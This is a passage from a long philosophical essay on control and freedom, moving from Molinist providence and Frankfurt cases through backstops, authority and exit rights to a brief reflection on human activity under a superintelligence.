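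Bergmann argues that complete control is no worse for freedom than the control that Molinists have always accepted. In Luke's gospel, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and seems to know that its owner will let it go when they say that the Lord needs it. Zimmerman himself thinks that the owner and the people in his own story are either all free or all unfree. Bergmann thinks the owner is free, so he concludes that they are too. Even if they are all free, the owner and the people in the story are under very different amounts of control. Someone who can get a man to lend his donkey, but can't get him to rob a traveller, has much less control over him than someone who can get him to do either.

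### Whether Eve could have done otherwise

Flint and Bergmann also argue that Eve could still have resisted. If she had, the counterfactual that she would sin would have been false. So she has power over her act and over whether the counterfactual is true, while God has no control over whether it is true.

Pearce (2020), in *Are We Free to Break the Laws of Providence?*, shows a drawback of this reply. He discusses Flint's defence of the Catholic doctrine that the pope can't err in certain solemn pronouncements. Flint suggests that God ensures that only someone who would freely avoid error becomes pope. The pope can then consider whether to declare that greed is a virtue, and if he chose to declare it, he would. But if he had been going to declare it, he would never have become pope. Pearce calls making this declaration a prevented option, one that a person has even though God has decided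 to ensure that they don't take it.

Molinists therefore accept that a choice can be free even when God has ensured what the person will choose. Pearce asks why they still think that nobody would be free if God determined everything.

The same problem affects the well-known consequence argument, which says that if determinism is true, our acts aren't up to us, because they follow from the past and the laws of nature, and neither of those is up to us. A parallel argument replaces the past and the laws with the counterfactuals and God's choice of circumstances. *Molinists (Still) Cannot Endorse the Consequence Argument* (2015) finds no relevant difference between the two arguments. Molinists can reject both, but they then need another reason for thinking that free choices must be undetermined.

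### Control for someone's good

Bergmann also objects to the word "manipulation", which suggests bad motives, harm and disrespect. Parents sometimes rightly steer their children, he writes, though they can take it too far. In his view, God is people's creator and is perfectly good, so God won't misuse the power. He thinks such control is good because it assures people that everything will work out well in the end.

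This defense of God's use of control depends on God being both perfect and the creator, so it wouldn't justify a lesser controller who had the same knowledge, even one who meant well, as Émile's tutor did.

### If determined choices can be free

Compatibilists think that determined choices can be free, so they can reject Adams's step 7 and Climenhaga and Rubio's premise about full explanation. Both assume that a person's act isn't free if things outside that person's influence settle everything that person does.

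The limit on what God can bring about also changes. In *Middle Knowledge* (1973), a short comment on Plantinga, Adams noted that if compatibilists are right, God can presumably create either a world in which Curley freely takes the bribe or one in which he freely refuses it. God only has to give him a character and a history that determine the choice God wants.

But this depends on God's power to make people. A controller who has to work with people as they are is still limited. If Curley's settled character would lead him to take the bribe in every situation the controller can arrange, the controller can't get him to refuse it, whether or not Curley's choices are determined.

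A compatibilist can also accept Zimmerman's objection, since some soft-liners think that another person's control takes away freedom even though impersonal causes don't. Hard-liners would reject the objection.

### Who selected the act

On any view of freedom, we can ask whether God selected what Eve did. If God sent the serpent because she would give in to it, God selected her sin. But Pearce observes that God might sometimes have put a person in the same circumstances even if that person would have chosen differently. In that case, God foresaw the choice without selecting it, like the restaurant owner who put soup on the menu because leeks were cheap.

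A controller can also select acts by choosing people instead of conditions, as God does with Flint's popes. An employer who wants a Sunday shift might hire only people who are happy to work Sundays. The employer then decides what its staff do without changing what any of them would do.

Pearce examines a view, drawn from the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, on which everything a person does comes from their own nature and God only chooses which possible people will exist. On this view, nobody could complain that God had pushed them into anything, but God would still have selected every act in history by deciding whom to create. So an act can come entirely from the person who performs it even though someone else selected it.

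It also matters whose purposes the selection serves. Suppose God foresees that if Anna's train is late, she will get talking to someone on the platform and take a job in York as a result, and that if it is on time, she will take a job in Leeds. God might delay the train because Anna will be happier in York. Or God might delay it because York is short of plumbers, even though she would be happier in Leeds. Her conversation, her reasons and her decision are the same in both cases, so if freedom depends only on how she decides, she is equally free in both. She has more to complain about if God delayed the train for York's sake, but God chose where she would live in either case.

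## Standing ready to override or repair

A God who knew what Anna would do on the platform could delay her train and leave the rest to her. A controller who knows less can let people choose and be ready to intervene if it doesn't like the result, as Rousseau did when the spoiled boy went out alone.

Some backstops block a particular action. A locked gate keeps a child off the road but leaves the child free to go anywhere else. Others rescue people from bad results, as a lifeguard does while leaving swimmers free to swim badly. A third kind guarantees an outcome whatever the person does. A driving instructor with a second steering wheel can make sure the car turns right, however the learner turns her own wheel.

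### Blocking an action

The Airbus A320 has a backstop that blocks a few dangerous actions. When a pilot moves the control stick, computers read the movement and work out how to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. In their ordinary mode, which Airbus calls normal law, the computers keep the plane within safe limits whatever the pilot does with the stick. One limit is on the angle at which the wings meet the air. A steeper angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the wings stall and no longer hold the plane up. In normal law, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back without stalling.

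On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia, and both engines lost too much thrust to keep it in the air. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. According to the 2010 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, the protection both helped and hindered him.

He was flying more slowly than he meant to. An alarm should have sounded, but ground warnings took priority and probably silenced it. In the last 50 feet he pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing. The protection let him do this without risking a stall, but it also weakened his nose-up command. The plane hit the water with its wings at an angle of 13 to 14 degrees to the oncoming air, below the limit of 17.5.

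The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from America's aviation regulator, says the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose. The NTSB put more weight on the low speed, because the protection would not have come on at the recommended speed. The evidence that the computers weakened the captain's command comes from a simulation by Airbus, and it is easier to trust because it doesn't favor the company. Airbus's training hadn't told pilots that this could happen, so the captain couldn't plan around the protection the way Hayek's man with the bonfire could plan around a law whose effects he knew.

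The protection was working only because the captain had started a small generator in the plane's tail soon after the bird strike, which kept the computers in normal law. If he had followed the order of the crew's checklist, he would have started it too late. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for only about a third of it.

This backstop gave Airbus very little control over the flight. It prevented a stall, but it worked the same way whether the captain headed for LaGuardia, an airport in New Jersey or the river. He chose the river, which the NTSB concluded gave people the best chance of surviving. A backstop that blocks a few actions leaves the person to choose among the rest, while one that blocked every action but one would be a guarantee of what the person did.

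### Guaranteeing what someone does

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) used a guarantee to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. At the time, almost every philosopher of free will accepted this principle.

Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part. He seems as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black.

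Black wants Jones to sell a field but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to keep the field, Black will make him decide to sell it, using hypnosis, a drug, direct interference with his brain, or whatever other method would leave him no alternative. Jones decides to sell for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

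Jones couldn't have avoided selling, yet he seems fully responsible, because everything happened as it would have without Black. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted as they did. Flint's story about Cuthbert and the iguana has the same structure.

Frankfurt accepted that Jones didn't control the sale, writing that "what action he performs is not up to him." Black decides what happens to the field, so the only thing left up to Jones is whether Black has to intervene.

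Black must know in time what Jones is going to decide. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide to sell, and never when he is about to decide to keep the field. Robert Kane, and later the philosopher David Widerker, asked how reliable such a sign could be. If the twitch guarantees the decision, something earlier has determined what Jones will decide, and a libertarian will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could twitch and then decide to keep the field, so he could have done otherwise. Black could prevent this by interfering before Jones decides, but then the decision wouldn't be Jones's own.

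Others reply that Jones could at least have failed to twitch. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses this alternative under the name "flicker of freedom". It seems too thin to matter, since Jones doesn't choose whether his face twitches.

*Free will and luck* (Harrison, 2005) examines several attempts to defend the case against Kane and Widerker. One of them, by Alfred Mele and David Robb, doesn't use the sign. Instead, a second process in the person's brain will produce the decision at a set moment unless his own deliberation produces it at that moment. This avoids the problem of the twitch, but it requires some stipulation about what happens if the two processes would lead to different decisions at the same instant.

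Kane and Widerker's objection is serious for anyone who wants to convince libertarians that Jones is responsible, but it hardly reduces Black's control over whether Jones sells the field. Suppose Jones sells 99 times in 100 after a twitch. If Black interferes whenever there is no twitch and otherwise leaves Jones alone, he will get his sale at least 99% of the time.

John Martin Fischer accepted part of the argument in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). He agreed that responsibility doesn't require control, in the sense of being able to do otherwise, but denied that this makes responsibility compatible with determinism. Determinism might excuse Jones because of how it brings about his decision, even if his lack of alternatives doesn't excuse him.

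Fischer later distinguished regulative control from guidance control. People have regulative control over an act if they can either do it or do something else. They have guidance control if the act comes from their own way of making decisions, which responds to reasons. Suppose the learner driver turns right because she wants to go to the shops. The instructor would have turned the car right if she hadn't, so the learner has no regulative control over its direction, but she does guide it. To check this, Fischer would ignore the instructor and ask whether the learner would have turned left given a good enough reason, such as a blocked road.

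With such an instructor beside her for life, she could guide every turn she ever made without being able to change where the car went. This would take a lot of luck, because she would always have to want the same turn as the instructor. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 20 turns without the instructor touching the wheel would be only about one in eight. Someone who only stands ready to step in can easily stay hidden for a single decision, but staying hidden for a lifetime also requires other kinds of control, such as choosing the person's circumstances or shaping what she wants.

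### Rescuing people from bad results

A rescuer lets people do as they like and then changes the outcome. Suppose Ruth grows apricots and expects a frost. The crop has a 90% chance of surviving if she tends heaters among the trees all night, and a 20% chance if she goes to bed. Her difference-making, which is how much the probability of an outcome changes with what she does, is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7.

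Now suppose that a controller watches the orchard. Whenever the frost would otherwise kill the crop, it brings in heaters of its own, and it saves a share *q* of the crops that would have died. The chance of survival is then 0.9 + 0.1*q* if Ruth tries and 0.2 + 0.8*q* if she doesn't, so:

difference made by trying = 0.7(1 − *q*)

| Share of failures repaired (*q*) | Crop survives if she tries | Crop survives if she doesn't | Difference |
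|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The repairs help Ruth most when she doesn't try, because more failures then need repair. This gives her less reason to try. If the crop is worth 100 coins to her and a night's sleep is worth 30, she should sit up when *q* is 0, since that gains her 70 coins on average. Once *q* passes four-sevenths, or about 0.57, she does better by going to bed.

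A controller that repairs more failures can therefore lead to fewer apricots. If it repairs 55% of failures, Ruth sits up and the crop survives 95.5% of the time. If it repairs 60%, she goes to bed and the survival rate falls to 68%. With Ruth in bed, the controller would have to repair more than 94% of failures to bring the rate back to 95.5%. Ruth is still slightly better off, because she values the sleep more than the apricots she loses. Insurers call this problem moral hazard.

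When *q* is 1, the crop is already safe, so Ruth can't sit up in order to save it if she understands her situation. She might still sit up because she likes the quiet or thinks that growers should look after their own trees. The controller will then have nothing to do nine times in ten, and seven times in ten that will be because her heaters saved a crop that the frost would have killed. She deserves credit for those crops for the same reason that Jones is responsible for selling his field.

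At zero, Ruth can still act for reasons of her own, and the result can still be her work, but the good of the apricots no longer gives her a reason to do it. How much this matters depends on why she grew them. She has lost very little if she loves orchards at night, but she has lost the point of the job if she was feeding her village. Similarly, a surgeon whose patients would all recover without her could still operate beautifully, but she could hardly do it for their sake. The controller could hide its heaters so that Ruth still felt needed, but she would be losing sleep over a danger that didn't exist.

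There are some results that no one else can repair. The controller can make sure that the crop survives, but not that Ruth is the one who saves it. If she cares about saving it herself, sitting up raises the chance of that from zero to 70%, whatever *q* is, since the other 20% of crops that survive without the controller would have survived without her too. The same goes for keeping a promise or learning the piano. A controller can also limit which failures it repairs. A superintelligence that prevented only disasters, for example, would leave people able to make a difference in everything else.

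### A power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that another person's power to interfere can make someone unfree even if it is never used. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that, on Pettit's view, people are free only if nobody can interfere with them in ways they don't control. The master can interfere whenever he pleases, so he dominates the slave. The same would be true of an employer who reserves a power but never uses it, if the worker has no control over its use.

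Ian Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer disagree. They hold that a power to interfere reduces someone's overall freedom only to the extent that the holder is likely to interfere, or to make the person do things to avoid interference. A slave whose master would certainly never interfere could do as much as anyone else. Few masters are that reliable, so Carter and Kramer can still say that real slaves have very little freedom.

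Pettit objects that people could then free themselves by flattery. If grovelling makes a bully less likely to interfere, it seems to make his victim freer, which is hard to believe. In Kramer's reply, Ernest wants to eat an apple, and Barry, a large bully, will let him only if he grovels first. Ernest could always have had the apple by grovelling, so grovelling gives him no new freedom. But Barry still makes him less free, because Kramer's measure, like Carter's, counts combinations of actions, and Ernest can't eat the apple without grovelling.

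Pettit's main reply is that a slave is unfree however unlikely the master is to interfere. As Goldwater describes it in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Pettit thinks the link between slavery and unfreedom is conceptual. Free people have a status that protects them, and someone without that status is under another's control even if no one ever interferes. Pettit therefore wants interference to be inaccessible, not merely improbable.

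Critics answer that nothing is inaccessible, since anyone might break the law and get away with it. Pettit asks only that people have enough protection to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Moen argues that rights reliable enough to pass this test would also promote freedom as Carter and Kramer measure it. The two sides would then often want the same institutions, although they still disagree about the slave with the kindly master.

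Carter and Kramer's disagreement with Pettit is reversed when someone has asked for the override. In one of Pettit's examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. That evening he asks for the key and she refuses. Carter and Kramer would say that she makes him unfree to have a drink from the cupboard that night, just as a thief would. Pettit would say that she doesn't, because she is following his instructions.

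Suppose instead that his sister takes the key without asking him, but would give it back at once 95 times in 100. Carter and Kramer would probably count him as freer this evening under his sister than under his friend, while Pettit would say that only his sister dominates him. Carter and Kramer better explain whether he can have a drink, but Pettit's account is better for judging who is running his life.

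Even though he asked for the override, he would depend on his friend's goodwill if she could keep the key after the 24 hours and nobody would make her hand it over. Moen stresses that, on Pettit's view, her wanting to do what he told her can't just be a happy coincidence. The length of the notice matters too. If he could have the key back within a minute, the arrangement would do little to keep him from drinking, but if he had to wait ten years, his younger self would be controlling his life.

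Pettit's approach fits control better, because control extends to whatever the controller could bring about, even if it never does. But the man also has a reason to care about the odds, since what he can plan on doing this evening depends on them.

### Superiors who are too busy

Many people with the power to overrule others seldom know enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. When a minister signs whatever her officials put in front of her, she has formal authority but they have real authority.

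In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each look into the possible projects. Suppose they are a museum's director and its curator, and the museum needs an exhibition. *E* is the chance that the director finds out what every option is worth, and *e* is the chance that the curator does. If the director knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the curator knows, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be a disaster. If neither knows, there is no exhibition. The curator gains *b* when the museum puts on his favourite, and he works until:

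(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

Here *g*′(*e*) is the added burden on him of making success slightly more likely. The left side shrinks as *E* grows, just as Ruth's difference-making shrinks as *q* grows. The curator's work affects the choice only when the director doesn't know the options herself, so if she always knows them, he has no reason to work.

Suppose the director's favourite is worth 100 to the museum, the curator's is worth 90 on average, and his costs are such that *e* equals 1 − *E*:

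| How often the director knows the options | How often the curator does | Average value to the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always | 90 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 72.5 |
| Always | Never | 100 |

A director who knows the options half the time gets a worse result than one who never knows them, even if we ignore the time she spends learning them. She overrules the curator often enough to discourage him, but still needs him the rest of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior does best by taking on more subordinates than she would if their effort were fixed, because they know that an overloaded superior will approve most of what they propose. Promising to be less involved wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe her.

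Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzling money. But it stifles initiative when the subordinate's job is to find out what would be best.

A superior who is never overloaded is like the director who always knows. She always knows enough to reject a proposal, so her formal authority is also real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors can encourage initiative by building a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and firms can do so by giving up the right to make certain decisions. But this director gets 100 without any initiative from the curator. She might still let him choose because she wants him to have work of his own. He would then depend on her continuing to want that, like the slave with the kindly master.

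Aghion and Tirole give another reason for leaving decisions to subordinates, one that applies however much the superior knows. Employers usually let people choose their own clothes and haircuts and decide how to live outside work, because these choices matter a lot to the employee and very little to the firm. An employer who made these choices for employees would have to pay higher wages to get anyone to accept the job. This protects the curator even from a director who knows everything, but only if the curator can turn the job down.

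## Leaving: exit as a test of control

A curator who can turn down a job can also quit later if the director's terms get worse. Many people think this ability to leave separates living within someone's conditions from being under their control. The test is attractive because it seems easy to apply. We only have to find out whether a person can leave, not how much the controller foresees or where the person's wants came from.

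*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines how leaving affects those in charge. When a firm, a party or a state gets worse, people can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving, so they have longer to complain. In Nigeria, Hirschman had seen the state railway serve its customers badly even though lorries competed with it over long distances. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway could count on public money to cover its losses.

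Exit restrains a controller only if the controller wants people to stay. Some rulers prefer their critics to leave. Hirschman noted that those in power in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

### How much worse conditions can get

Suppose a controller does want to keep someone. Staying is worth 10 to her, her outside option (the best life available to someone who leaves) is worth 7, and leaving costs 1. She would get 6 by leaving, so the controller can worsen her conditions by 4 before she goes. If leaving costs 5, she would get only 2, and the controller can worsen her conditions by 8. In general:

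margin = value of staying − outside option + cost of leaving

| Situation | Staying | Outside option | Cost of leaving | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is cheap | 10 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaving is expensive | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| The outside option is worse | 10 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Staying is better | 14 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Suppose a worker prefers staying to leaving by a margin of 4. A controller can double that margin by making it harder to leave, by spoiling her alternatives, or by treating her better. Better treatment is the best of these for her. But if the controller then asks her to work nights, which she dislikes by 6, she will agree because her margin is now 8, although she would have left when it was 4.

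The margin limits how much worse off the controller can make her, but the controller can still change what she does. If she only slightly prefers farming to music, it can make her a musician however easily she could leave. It can also give her many small instructions. If each makes her worse off by 0.01, she will put up with 400 of them even when leaving is easy.

When an employer has to offer everyone the same terms, workers with small margins can protect those who are stuck. Suppose ten workers have margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. If the employer worsens the terms by 5, the four workers with margins below 5 leave, and it gains 5 from each of the other six. That makes 30 in total, and no other cut gains it more. The worker with a margin of 10 therefore loses only 5, because more of the others would leave over a bigger cut. An employer that knew everyone's margin and could set terms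 individually would take each worker's full margin, 55 in total, and lose nobody.

### The sleeper on the ship

People have long used the possibility of leaving to defend governments as well as employers. According to one well-known view, anyone who stays in a country they could leave has tacitly consented to its government. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can really choose to leave. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying aboard a ship, even though someone carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

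The sleeper can leave the ship only by dying, so the captain can take nearly everything that makes life on board worth living. A passenger who bought a ticket is in the same position once the ship is at sea. Hume thought a foreigner came closest to tacit consent when he settled in a country whose laws he already knew. Buying a ticket is a similar choice, and it may make the captain's power over the passenger fairer than his power over the sleeper, but it doesn't reduce that power during the voyage.

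Churches, clubs and families also set conditions for their members, including some that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them. Members who object may be told to "love it or leave it", as Green (1998) observes in *Rights of Exit*. He thinks the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights.

### Communities that anyone may leave

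Robert Nozick relied heavily on the right to leave in the "framework for utopia" that ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He first imagined that anyone could create a world and fill it with people, who could leave to create worlds of their own. If I create a world in which everyone serves me, they will all leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather leave. Because people can leave without difficulty or loss and have unlimited alternatives, nobody can keep them on worse terms than they could get elsewhere.

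Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposed the closest alternative, a society of many communities that people may join or leave. A community could be as strict as its members liked, though the wider society had to respect everyone's liberty.

Chandran Kukathas defended a similar view of cultural and religious groups, most fully in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He held that a group may run its affairs by its own standards, however illiberal, provided its members are free to leave and there is a wider society that will take them in. But he denied that having a lot to lose by leaving makes members unfree to leave.

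Kukathas may be right about freedom. A worker whose employer doubles her pay would lose more by quitting than before, and it would be strange to say that the raise took away her freedom to quit. But because she has more to lose, her employer can ask more of her, so a measure of control has to include what she would lose by leaving.

### Leaving with nothing

Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. When some members of a colony in Manitoba joined another church, the colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of its property. Canada's highest court ruled in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they were not entitled to one. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that the colony's rules made abandoning it almost impossible because leaving cost members so much.

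Pigeon was surely right about how hard it is to leave. Someone who leaves such a colony at forty has no savings and no house, and knows few people outside. But a right to take a share would also change life for those who stay. They might have to sell land whenever someone left, and they joined to hold property in common, not in shares that anyone could withdraw. A fixed payment, such as a year's rent and the cost of learning a trade, would make leaving much easier without breaking up the farm.

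A later case raised the question of who decides that someone has left. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in 1992 that Hutterites traditionally punish a member by shunning, which ranges from making him eat and worship alone to avoiding him completely. If he refuses to accept his punishment, they consider him to have removed himself from the church rather than been expelled. The court set aside this expulsion because the colony hadn't given the man fair notice. If a group can both make staying miserable and decide what counts as leaving, that someone "left" is weak evidence that he chose to go.

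### Growing up without the means to leave

The members in *Hofer* had at least found another church they wanted to join. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin was more worried about people who never get that far. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that a formal right to leave does little for many girls in strongly patriarchal groups. Those with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. They may get less schooling than their brothers, marry early, and grow up believing they couldn't manage alone. Leaving may also mean losing everyone they love.

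Whether someone leaves depends on what she believes about the outside world. In the first row of the table, the outside option is worth 7. If her family persuades her that it is worth 2, the margin rises from 4 to 9, even though nobody has physically prevented her from leaving or made the outside world worse.

Nozick accepted that children must learn what alternatives exist, but noticed that a community might not want its young people to hear about the sexual freedom in another community a hundred miles away. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, about two years before state law allowed. An Amish child can still leave the community as an adult, but with less of the education that most jobs outside it require.

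Kukathas could reply that any authority strong enough to prepare every child for leaving would have to supervise how every family raised its children. That's a serious danger, but a modest requirement, such as schooling up to sixteen, involves far less supervision.

People who can't or won't leave may still be able to change their conditions. *Varied Moral World*, Parekh's reply to Okin's earlier work, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves to school, partly to reassure their conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. They used a tradition to change both their families' expectations and the school's, a kind of voice that a test based on exit would miss.

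### When only some can leave

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would open only once and let only one person through. Nobody tries. Each person is free to leave as long as the others don't, but they aren't free to leave together.

Cohen meant the room to describe workers under capitalism. He accepted that almost any British worker could escape working for an employer by opening a small business, as many poor immigrants had. But he thought only a limited number of these businesses could exist, so each worker could be free to escape wage labour even though most would have to stay in it.

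This affects how well exit restrains a controller. If the jailer needs all ten prisoners, each has some power over him, because he has to keep everyone content. If he can manage with nine, he can make the room much worse, lose the one person who leaves, and then treat the others as he likes. Similarly, a country may readily admit one emigrant from next door but close its border if a million try to come.

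### What mobility did for coal miners

American coal companies in the early twentieth century often owned the houses in their towns and the only store within reach. In a popular song, a miner owes his soul to the company store. The economic historian Price Fishback tested this reputation in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986) and found that company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby, and that permanent debt wasn't typical.

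Fishback's explanation was that miners could move. Hundreds of mines competed for workers, and a miner comparing them would consider wages, rents and store prices together. Suppose a miner spends $30 a month at his mine's store, and another mine offers the same wage and fair store prices. If moving costs $12 and he expects to stay at the new mine for a year, the move costs him $1 a month. His current store can therefore overcharge him by only about 3% before he would do better to leave. A mine whose store charges more than that has to pay higher wages to keep him.

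This is good evidence that exit can limit how badly a controller treats people, even when it owns their homes. Exit protected miners less in a slump, when other mines weren't hiring, and it gave them no say in how the town was run. Miners who left usually had to accept another company's rule.

### Workers who could leave but don't

Leaving should be easier still on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks such as labelling pictures, because workers can switch employers in seconds. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube, Jeff Jacobs, Suresh Naidu and Siddharth Suri measured how strongly these workers respond to pay. They compared tasks in a large set of postings, using machine learning to separate the effect of pay from the effects of other differences between tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random.

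Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of its workers. If workers moved freely to whoever paid best, it would lose nearly all of them after even a small cut. By the standard formula for an employer with this kind of power, it would make the most profit by paying about 9 cents for work worth a dollar to it. Few employers may cut pay that far, but workers' freedom to leave would do little to stop them.

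Workers may respond so little because comparing hundreds of tasks takes time and might gain them only a few cents. They may also like some tasks more than others. A miner choosing where his family would live had much more reason to compare, so these results don't show that people would be equally slow to leave a bad town or marriage. Still, the results show that people's freedom to leave, even when they have many alternatives, may not restrain whoever sets the terms. That depends on how many people would leave if conditions got slightly worse.

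No employer on the site controls much of anyone's life, however badly it pays. It has power only over a task that may last two minutes, whereas a Hutterite colony shapes nearly everything its members do.

### Self-government without a way out

A place can be hard to leave even if nobody else controls the people there. Suppose an island republic has a thousand adults, whose language nobody speaks elsewhere. Leaving would be so hard on each of them that a dictator could take almost anything from them without driving them away. But the islanders have no dictator. They vote on the laws they live under and change those they come to regret. By the exit test, they are as controlled as the sleeper on the ship, which seems wrong because together they also hold the captain's power.

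The defence works better for the islanders as a group than for each of them. If the same 600 people win every vote, they can make the other 400 do the unpleasant work, and the 400 can't leave. Changing majorities protect an islander, because today's winners have reason to worry about how the losers will treat them later. Limits on the laws a majority can make or change also protect her. Where these protections hold, a citizen who can't leave may have more say over her conditions than a miner who can.

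### Doors that lead to the same place

Exit can also be merely nominal if one controller sets the conditions everywhere. Suppose a coal company owns every town a miner can reach and lets him move whenever he likes. In the table, the company then sets both the value of staying and the outside option. It can lower the two together, so he will never gain by moving. He may change towns every month, like a driver who switches between apps with identical terms, and still be under the company's control.

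It isn't always obvious whether someone who leaves has escaped the conditions another person controls. A worker's new employer may have the same owner as the old one, or a neighbouring state may send back anyone a powerful ruler wants. Hume described settlers who leave for an uninhabited region, hoping to recover their native freedom, but find that their prince still claims them as subjects. They have escaped the conditions he controls only if he can't enforce that claim.

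Counting controllers is not enough either. If competition drives separately owned mines to offer the same poor terms, the miner gains as little by moving as he would if one company owned them all. But no owner controls him, just as none of the forty bakers controlled the stranger they all turned away. A test based only on whether he can find something better would not distinguish separate owners from a single company.

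### Who keeps the door open

Nozick's communities and Kukathas's groups both need an outside authority to stop them from holding members against their will. That authority can then decide whether anyone can leave a group, and its own subjects need a way to leave it too. A second authority could guarantee that, but people would then need protection from the second authority.

Rulers are most tempted to close the border when people most want to leave. Hume thought that a prince who saw many of his subjects emigrating would "with great reason and justice" stop them, to keep his kingdom from emptying. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall. The wall made leaving harder, so the government no longer had to make staying more attractive. Some people had put off leaving because they could always go later. Pettit would say that the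 government had dominated them all along, because they were relying on a choice the government could take away.

A guarantee of exit is safer when several independent powers would each have to withdraw it, although they may all decide to. East Germans were able to leave in 1989 partly because Hungary, which their government didn't control, let them cross into Austria. Hirschman later argued that exit and voice had strengthened each other that autumn, as departures through Hungary helped set off protests at home. Some protesters in Leipzig chanted that they were staying.

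Giving people a vote over the guarantor doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 2016 British voters chose by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, and at the end of 2020 they lost the automatic right to live and work in 26 of its countries. Most of those who had already moved could stay, but people who had been keeping the option open for later lost it, including millions who had voted to remain.

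## Human activity inside a world run by a superintelligence

East Germans could leave through Hungary in 1989 because their government didn't run Hungary. If one superintelligence set the conditions everywhere, people could move as often as they liked and still live under those conditions. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, fears something similar from states that use AI. Such states could detect people organising against them almost at once, and nobody can settle on land outside every state.

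People in such a world might still be very busy. The columnist Ezra Klein (2026), writing in the New York Times, doubts forecasts of a future without work because people are good at finding things to do. Nobody in our farming past would have guessed that making podcasts could be a full-time job. Klein finds it much easier to imagine people gradually losing their control and understanding of public life to machines. He asks Americans whether they would press a button that permanently made China the world's leading power, in exchange for new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps never having to work again. Anyone who pressed it would still have plenty to do, but much less control over the conditions in which they did it.

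In *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a comfortable version of this bargain in 1840. He feared that democratic peoples would come under "an immense and tutelary power" that looked after their pleasures and watched over their fate. It would resemble a parent, except that it would keep its subjects in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would seldom force anyone to act, but it would cover society with small, uniform rules that got in people's way until they stopped trying.

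Tocqueville thought elections could survive under such a power. Citizens would shake off their dependence just long enough to choose their masters. He was also inclined to think that freedom mattered more in small affairs than in great ones, because people whose small affairs are controlled feel it every day. He thought, too, that people who never run their own lives would be bad at choosing who should run the country.

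### A plant to water

Part of Tocqueville's fear is psychological, and a nursing home study offers a small test of it. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that residents declined partly because they had almost nothing to decide. At a Connecticut home, the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their own furniture, choose a plant to look after, and pick which of two nights to see a film. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff decided who saw the film on which night.

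Three weeks later, nurses rated 93% of the first group as improved, compared with 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, and 13 of the 44 in the second.

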